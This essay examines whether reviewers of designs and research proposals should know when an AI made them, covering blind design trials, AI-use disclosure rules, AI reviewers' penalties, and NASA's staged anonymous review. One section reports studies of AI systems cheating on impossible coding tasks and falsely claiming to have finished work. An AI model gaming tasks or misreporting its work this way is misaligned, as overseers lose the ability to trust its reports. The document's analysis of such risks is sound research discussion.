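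Five professional designers and the AI system each planned both communities, Huilongguan and Dahongmen. They all worked from the same starting conditions and broad concept, which included where the business centre should go. The 100 judges then chose between a human plan and an AI plan in ten pairs, five for each community. In Huilongguan, the AI plans won all five pairs, with 57% to 85% of the votes. In Dahongmen, the votes split almost evenly, and no plan received more than 57%.

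A hundred judges can measure the preference within each pair fairly precisely, but they can't make up for having only ten pairs. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 62% for the AI's share. Treating each pair as one observation widens the interval to about 50% to 68%, so the AI's overall lead might be chance.

The selection also favoured the AI. Its plans came from the five best versions of the system saved during training, while each human designer submitted their only plan. The designers spent 50 to 100 minutes on the two communities, whereas real plans usually take weeks. Because human designers supplied the broad concept, the study tests who is better at filling in a layout, which is only part of planning a community.

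### Pictures that reveal their source

Reviewers can learn where an image came from before they consider the design. The file name may include the name of an AI model, the metadata may identify the camera or program used, and some image generators add a watermark. Organisers can remove most of these clues by re-exporting every image at the same size and in the same format, with a random number as its file name.

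In *DesignTaste*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared award-winning posters, packaging, books and other designs with images that six AI models made from the same 403 briefs. They hid file names, model names and whether a design had won an award. The briefs gave the subject, purpose and essential facts but usually left colour, layout and typography open, because describing how the winning design looked would have told the models to copy it.

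Some clues remained. Each winning design appeared as the first picture on its official page, which could show the whole work, a detail or a still from a film. The winners were also public, so a judge might recognise one. Rewriting a research idea makes it harder to recognise, but a famous poster can't be disguised without changing the design.

*DesignTaste* used an AI model as its judge, so it doesn't show how people would have scored the images. The judge gave all six image models lower average originality scores than the award winners. Only one model, ArtArk, scored higher than the winners overall. An ArtArk account hosts the benchmark's code, so someone with no connection to ArtArk should repeat the comparison.

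Having people draw every proposal in the same medium would hide more about its origin. In *Reviving Reflection-in-Action* (2026), participants used AI-generated images for inspiration but sketched their own product ideas on paper. The organisers scanned and numbered the sketches, and two experts rated them without knowing the experimental conditions. Researchers studying AI designs could similarly pay an illustrator to redraw every human and AI design in one style. As with rewritten proposals, the original designers should check the redrawn versions.

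Redrawing works for a chair or a city because the drawing only represents what someone will build. A poster's colours and lettering are the design itself, so redrawing it would remove what the judges are supposed to score.

People may be able to tell AI designs from human ones even when both are made in the same medium. In *BrickBench* (Kulits, Xu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents designed LEGO models from written descriptions, using a standard digital library of parts. When people compared these with models by human designers, they identified the human one in 323 of 360 comparisons, or 90%. Choosing between two models is easier than judging one alone, and by a standard conversion, this result corresponds to about 81% accuracy for models seen one at a time. That is slightly better than the accuracy of the reviewers of the physics plans.

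The clues to whether a person or an AI made a LEGO design were probably in the design itself, such as clever uses of unusual parts, since a plastic brick looks the same whoever places it. A blind panel for LEGO designs should therefore expect to recognise most of the AI's work. This may change as AI designs improve, so organisers need to test again with each generation of models whether reviewers can guess the source.

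### Simulations and measurements

Simulations avoid the label effect because the program applies the same test to every design. In *BrickBench*, software checks whether any parts overlap and whether the design stays still under gravity. A design fails if any point moves by more than three-quarters of the height of a stud, the small bump on top of a brick. Every design by the leading agent, GPT-6 Astra, passed when it could use the benchmark's building and checking tools, but only 40% passed without them.

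The contrast with the 90% result shows that passing the simulation can mean little. The best agents' designs nearly always stood up, but people could usually tell them from human designs, and Kulits and colleagues conclude that the agents' designs fell short of the human ones. The simulation also treats connected bricks as one solid object and ignores how firmly the studs grip, so a design that passes might still sag or fall apart when built.

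Measurements can favour the AI even though they don't depend on who or what made a plan. Zheng and colleagues calculated how many kinds of service residents could reach within 15 minutes on foot or by bike, and how well parks and open space covered each community. The AI system had trained on more than a million trial plans to maximise these two measures, while human designers also consider things the measures leave out. One AI plan in the supplement scored reasonably well even though it put schools next to hospitals, which planners try to avoid. The system stopped doing this after the organisers added a rule against it.

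The AI's plans did best on the measurements in Dahongmen but best in the blind votes in Huilongguan. In Dahongmen, its best plan beat every human plan on both measures, but the judges showed no clear preference for its plans. In Huilongguan, no plan was best on both measures, yet the judges preferred the AI's plan in every pair. The judges were evidently responding to something other than the two measures, so neither set of results could have replaced the other.

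A company could first use simulations to reject designs that can't work, then have people judge the rest blind. The judges would spend less time looking for mechanical faults, which they may miss anyway, and more time considering whether the designs are good.

It also helps to ask judges about a decision they might really make. In *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026), 12 designers made 1,019 blind choices between sets of AI-generated work, each time picking the set they would hand to a client or declaring a tie. The study compared AI systems with each other, not with people. Its question is clearer than asking for a "quality" score. In the closest contest between two systems, the designers chose one 51% of the time and the other 37%, and declared a tie in the remaining 12%. If they had been forced to choose, some of those ties would have looked like preferences.

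## When reviewers should learn the source

Besides scoring proposals, a funder decides how carefully to check each one and who will answer for mistakes, and a proposal's source can matter for both decisions. Some funders and conferences now require applicants to declare their use of AI, so the source often can't stay secret permanently. The remaining questions are when to reveal it and to whom.

### Should an AI author make reviewers more suspicious?

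Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that reviewers will find errors harder to catch in AI-written research than in human research. They focus on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They expect AI agents to do more and more of this work while people move into a role like that of a funding body. The danger is that the research convinces everyone that a new AI system is safe when it isn't, even if no agent meant to deceive anyone.

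Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which tends to remove only the errors that people notice. AI systems may also make errors that no person would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested. Later systems might use arguments that no human can follow.

Bowkis and colleagues present an argument, not an experiment on how often reviewers catch each kind of error. They cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples, but they accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

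If AI-written proposals are more likely to have certain faults, a reviewer who knows the source can decide where to look. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, 30 of them AI-written, and a serious fault occurs in 20% of the AI proposals and 2% of the human ones. About seven proposals would have the fault. If the funder can do only 30 thorough checks, checking the AI proposals would find about six of the faulty ones, while checking 30 proposals at random would find about two. If it can check all 100, it will find all seven without knowing any proposal's source.

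Knowing the source is most useful when organisers can't check every proposal. If they have the resources, it is better to check all proposals in the same way. A study that compares human and AI proposals has to do this, or it will have the same gap as Gupta and Pruthi's search for copied methods, which covered only AI documents.

Even when few proposals can be checked, only a checker outside the panel needs to know the source. The checker should also check some human proposals. Otherwise, the panel will have reason to suspect that an AI wrote any proposal that comes with a list of faults.

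Checklists don't help with faults that nobody knows to look for. A reviewer could trust persuasive writing less when it comes from an AI. The Stanford follow-up gives some support for this, because the AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores after researchers carried out the ideas. But each reviewer would discount the writing by a different amount. An analyst could be more consistent by applying one discount after the blind scoring, based on a record of how each source's past proposals turned out. No such record exists for current models, so any discount today would be a guess.

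Bowkis and colleagues also worry that many pieces of AI research will share errors because the agents have the same training. Suppose ten funded projects each have a 20% chance of failing. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that they all fail is 20%.

Scoring or checking proposals one at a time won't reveal this problem. Whoever chooses the final set needs to know which proposals came from the same system, but they don't need to know that it was an AI. A note that proposals 4, 9 and 17 share a source would be enough, and it would be just as useful for three proposals from one human laboratory.

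### Rules on declaring AI use

ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper to include a section on AI use. Authors must say whether AI helped propose hypotheses, design experiments, implement methods or interpret results. The policy only recommends disclosing that AI drafted text, so it is stricter about the source of the ideas than the wording. Authors remain responsible for everything in the paper.

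For its 2026 conference, ICLR announced that it would reject papers with extensive, undisclosed use of language models. It used AI detectors only to select papers for closer review, and senior reviewers had to find concrete evidence, such as invented references, before ICLR acted.

These rules make it hard to run a blind trial at the conference without the organisers' help, because teams must declare an AI's role in a section that reviewers see. The organisers could remove the AI-use section from the reviewers' copies, but they would have to do this for every paper, because one without the section would stand out.

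The declarations also show that a simple "human" or "AI" label now means little at such a venue. Leysen and colleagues read the AI-use sections of 160 papers submitted for the 2027 conference. Every paper reported some use of AI, though one mentioned it only as part of its method. Of the rest, 61 reported help with writing at most, 37 reported help with code, 37 reported help with the research itself, and 24 reported that an AI did some of the research largely on its own. A blind trial there would have to compare degrees of AI use.

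NIH, the main US funder of medical research, does not consider an application to be the applicant's original idea if AI "substantially developed" any section of it (*Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*, 2025). The notice doesn't define "substantially", but it allows AI help with limited aspects of an application. If NIH detects AI after making an award, it can refer the case for a misconduct investigation, withhold future awards or end the grant. It also limits each lead researcher to six applications a year, because some had used AI tools to submit more than 40 in a single round.

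An outside team therefore can't safely enter AI-written proposals in an NIH round as its own work. Withdrawing them before any award might avoid the penalties listed, but the team would still have passed off the AI's ideas as its own. It would be safer to have a mock panel of experienced reviewers score AI-written proposals mixed with old human applications, used with their authors' permission. No funding would depend on the scores, so the reviewers would have less reason to take care, which is the usual weakness of such experiments.

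STScI's *JWST Key Policies*, for the James Webb Space Telescope, allow AI-generated text if the team names the program, its version and the date, and explains how the program was used. STScI disqualifies proposals that leave this out. The statement goes in the reference list of the anonymised proposal, so reviewers can see which chatbot the team used without knowing who is on the team. For the Hubble telescope, STScI's *HST Preparation of the PDF Attachment* also "strongly discouraged" AI use, which gives reviewers another reason to disapprove of a team that discloses it.

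None of these aims requires reviewers to see the declaration while scoring. Staff can check whether an application is eligible and keep a record of who is responsible for it. Leysen and colleagues suggest this for venues that use AI reviewers. Authors would still have to declare their AI use, but the venue would not pass the declaration on to the reviewer.

### How AI reviewers respond to the declarations

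Leysen and colleagues based that suggestion on an experiment in October and November 2026. They took 150 of the ICLR papers and replaced only the text of the AI-use section, with statements ranging from no AI use to an AI author. Six AI reviewers then rated the different versions from 0 to 10. Five were language models, and the sixth, Jev, is a decision model that gives probabilities instead of writing text. The table shows how far each statement changed the average rating, compared with a statement of no AI use, when the reviewers gave a rating without writing a review first:

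| AI reviewer | AI helped with writing | AI agent ran the research, authors reviewed it | AI did everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.01 | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.07 | −0.14 | −4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.06 | −0.48 | −0.52 |

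Declaring AI help with writing did not significantly change any reviewer's ratings, and neither did declaring help with code or research for the four reviewers that saw those statements. The statement about an AI agent significantly lowered the ratings from Jev, Sonnet and Argon. All six reviewers gave significantly lower ratings when told that AI had done everything.

Even a small penalty can get a paper rejected. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers based on one AI reviewer's ratings, then added a statement to one accepted paper at a time that an agent had run the research. For the three reviewers that penalised this, the statement raised the share of accepted papers that were rejected by 8 to 18 percentage points, compared with a second review without it.

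Flash's penalty for an AI author fell from 4.12 points to 0.51 when it had to write a review before giving a rating. Sonnet's and Argon's penalties also shrank, but Pro's didn't. Making human reviewers write their justification before giving a score might have a similar effect, though nobody has tested it here.

The experiment included no human reviewers, so its numbers can't be used to predict how they would react. It also used only one wording for each level of AI use. The statement that AI did everything was the only declaration of AI use that didn't say the authors took responsibility for the paper, and this omission may explain some of the penalty.

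Leysen and colleagues argue that a reviewer who thinks AI-run experiments deserve more doubt should examine the code and data, whereas these AI reviewers lowered the rating without checking either. They compare this to marking a paper down because a master's student collected the data. I would not go quite so far, since a reviewer with no time to check has to rely on averages, and AI-run experiments may be wrong more often. But a sound paper is then marked down for the faults of others, and its authors learn to say less about their use of AI next time.

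### How NASA and Hubble open the file in stages

Astronomers have used staged disclosure since 2018 to hide the identities of human applicants. From 2001 to 2012, Hubble proposals led by men succeeded more often than those led by women. STScI tried making the leader's name less prominent, which didn't help. In 2017 it invited two social scientists, Stefanie Johnson and Jessica Kirk, to watch the panels. Reid reports in *Hubble Cycle 26 TAC and Anonymous Peer Review* that they found no gender bias in the grades reviewers gave before meeting, but the usual gap appeared in the final results. Panels had talked about the people behind the proposal in almost half of their discussions.

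NASA's *Standards for Dual-Anonymous Peer Review* (2023) sets out the procedure that its research programmes now follow. At first the panel receives only the anonymised proposal, without the separate file on the team. It judges the proposal's scientific merit, relevance to NASA and cost, while a monitor makes sure that nobody discusses who the team might be, and can stop the discussion if necessary. Reviewers who think they recognise a team and may have a conflict of interest privately tell the NASA official in charge, who never confirms the guess.

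The panel then finalises every grade and written evaluation before opening the second file, which it does only for proposals with a realistic chance of funding. Keeping the other files closed protects teams that revise and resubmit a rejected proposal.

The panel grades each of these teams as "uniquely qualified", "qualified" or "not qualified". NASA expects nearly all to be "qualified", and the panel must justify any other grade in writing. It can't change the scientific grade. NASA officials make the final recommendations, and they can turn down an unqualified team or consider the balance of the programme.

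Hubble's version gave panels even less power in the second stage. A panel could flag a proposal for disqualification if the team clearly couldn't do the work, but it couldn't recommend a replacement, so a reviewer couldn't abuse the check to promote a friend's proposal. *Doling out Hubble time with dual-anonymous evaluation* (Strolger and Natarajan, 2019) reports that most panels in the first year decided not to open the files, because the proposals had already convinced them that the teams were competent.

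### What changed after the names were hidden

In the first anonymous Hubble round, 12 of 138 proposals led by women succeeded (8.7%), compared with 28 of 351 led by men (8.0%). Women won only one more place than they would have at the men's rate, although the result was widely welcomed as a reversal. Reid warned against drawing broad conclusions from such an unusual round. *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024) reports that men again had the higher success rate in the next three rounds.

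The gap between men's and women's success rates seems to have narrowed. Berkowitz (2021), in *Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction*, reports that it shrank from about five percentage points to about one. But *ESA Science Programme Missions* gives average success rates of 25.1% for men and 22.2% for women in the four rounds just before names were hidden, a gap of about three points. Part of the improvement may therefore have come before reviews were anonymized.

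Johnson and Kirk's later analysis is better evidence because it is based on how reviewers behaved, with data on 15,545 applicants over 16 rounds. According to Harvard Kennedy School's summary, male reviewers rated women's proposals significantly worse than men's when they knew the applicants' names, and stopped doing so once the names were hidden.

Newcomers gained the most. Berkowitz reports that researchers who had never led a successful Hubble proposal went from about 5% of the winners to 30%. A newcomer's chances may not have risen sixfold, because more newcomers may have applied once reputation counted for less, and some teams may have put a junior member in charge. NASA's *Dual Anonymous Peer Review (DAPR)* reports that in three NASA programmes, the success rate of smaller universities and colleges more than doubled, while the rates of major research universities barely changed. In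 NASA's survey, 80% of reviewers said the procedure had improved the quality of the review.

All of these compare different years, and other things changed between those years too. They also concern bias between groups of people, so we can't use them to estimate the size of any bias against AI. But they show that large organisations can run a staged review for years, with reviewers' support, and still check the teams before spending money.

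### Applying the procedure to an AI author

The first stage could stay almost the same for AI-written proposals. Every applicant, whether or not they used AI, would submit a proposal and a second file containing the declaration of AI use. Reviewers would score the proposals, lock their scores, and then guess each proposal's source before the organisers opened any of the second files.

The monitor would probably prevent less bias than at Hubble. There, the bias appeared when reviewers talked to each other, which a monitor can stop, but the experiments on AI labels mostly found bias in people rating texts alone. A monitor can keep one reviewer's suspicion from spreading to the others but can't remove it. NASA doesn't aim for perfect anonymity either, and relies on proposals that give reviewers little reason to talk about the team.

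The second stage would need bigger changes. NASA normally assumes that a team able to write an excellent proposal is able to do the work, so the panel only has to confirm it. That assumption fails if an AI wrote the proposal, because the people submitting it may not know how to run the experiment. It is also weaker for a human team that had a lot of help from AI. So the panel's check of the team, which was optional at Hubble, would have to be mandatory.

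The second file should therefore list who will carry out the project and who will answer for it. If an AI wrote the proposal, the file should also include the system's name and version, the number of drafts it produced, and how people chose and edited the submitted one. NASA already uses a stricter form of the second stage, but sparingly, for projects that depend on special facilities. It lets officials fund a project on condition that the team fixes certain weaknesses. For an AI-written proposal, the condition could be a short pilot study run by the people named in the file.

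Opening the file may prompt someone to look for errors that the AI system is known to make. NASA's ban on changing the grade seems too strict if they find one, such as an experiment that relies on a nonexistent dataset. The organisers could describe the error to reviewers who still don't know the source and let them rescore the proposal. They should run the same search on every shortlisted proposal, including those by human teams.

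The second stage could also bring back the label effect. A reviewer who gave a proposal a high score while blind could learn that an AI wrote it and then find the team "not qualified". Requiring a written reason makes this harder. Organisers should also publish how many proposals from each source failed the check, although it would take several rounds to reveal a bias. Suppose ten AI and ten human proposals reach the second stage, and four AI proposals and one human proposal fail. If the five failures were spread at random, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen about 30% of the time.

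Staged disclosure suits decisions in which a missed error would waste a grant. It works less well for the case that worries Bowkis and colleagues, because a mistaken belief that an AI system is safe could lead a company to release it before anyone finds the error. An unfairly low score would do much less harm. Organisers could tell one panel the source from the start and ask a second panel to score the same work blind. If reviewers were assigned to the panels at random, comparing the scores would also measure the effect of knowing the source.
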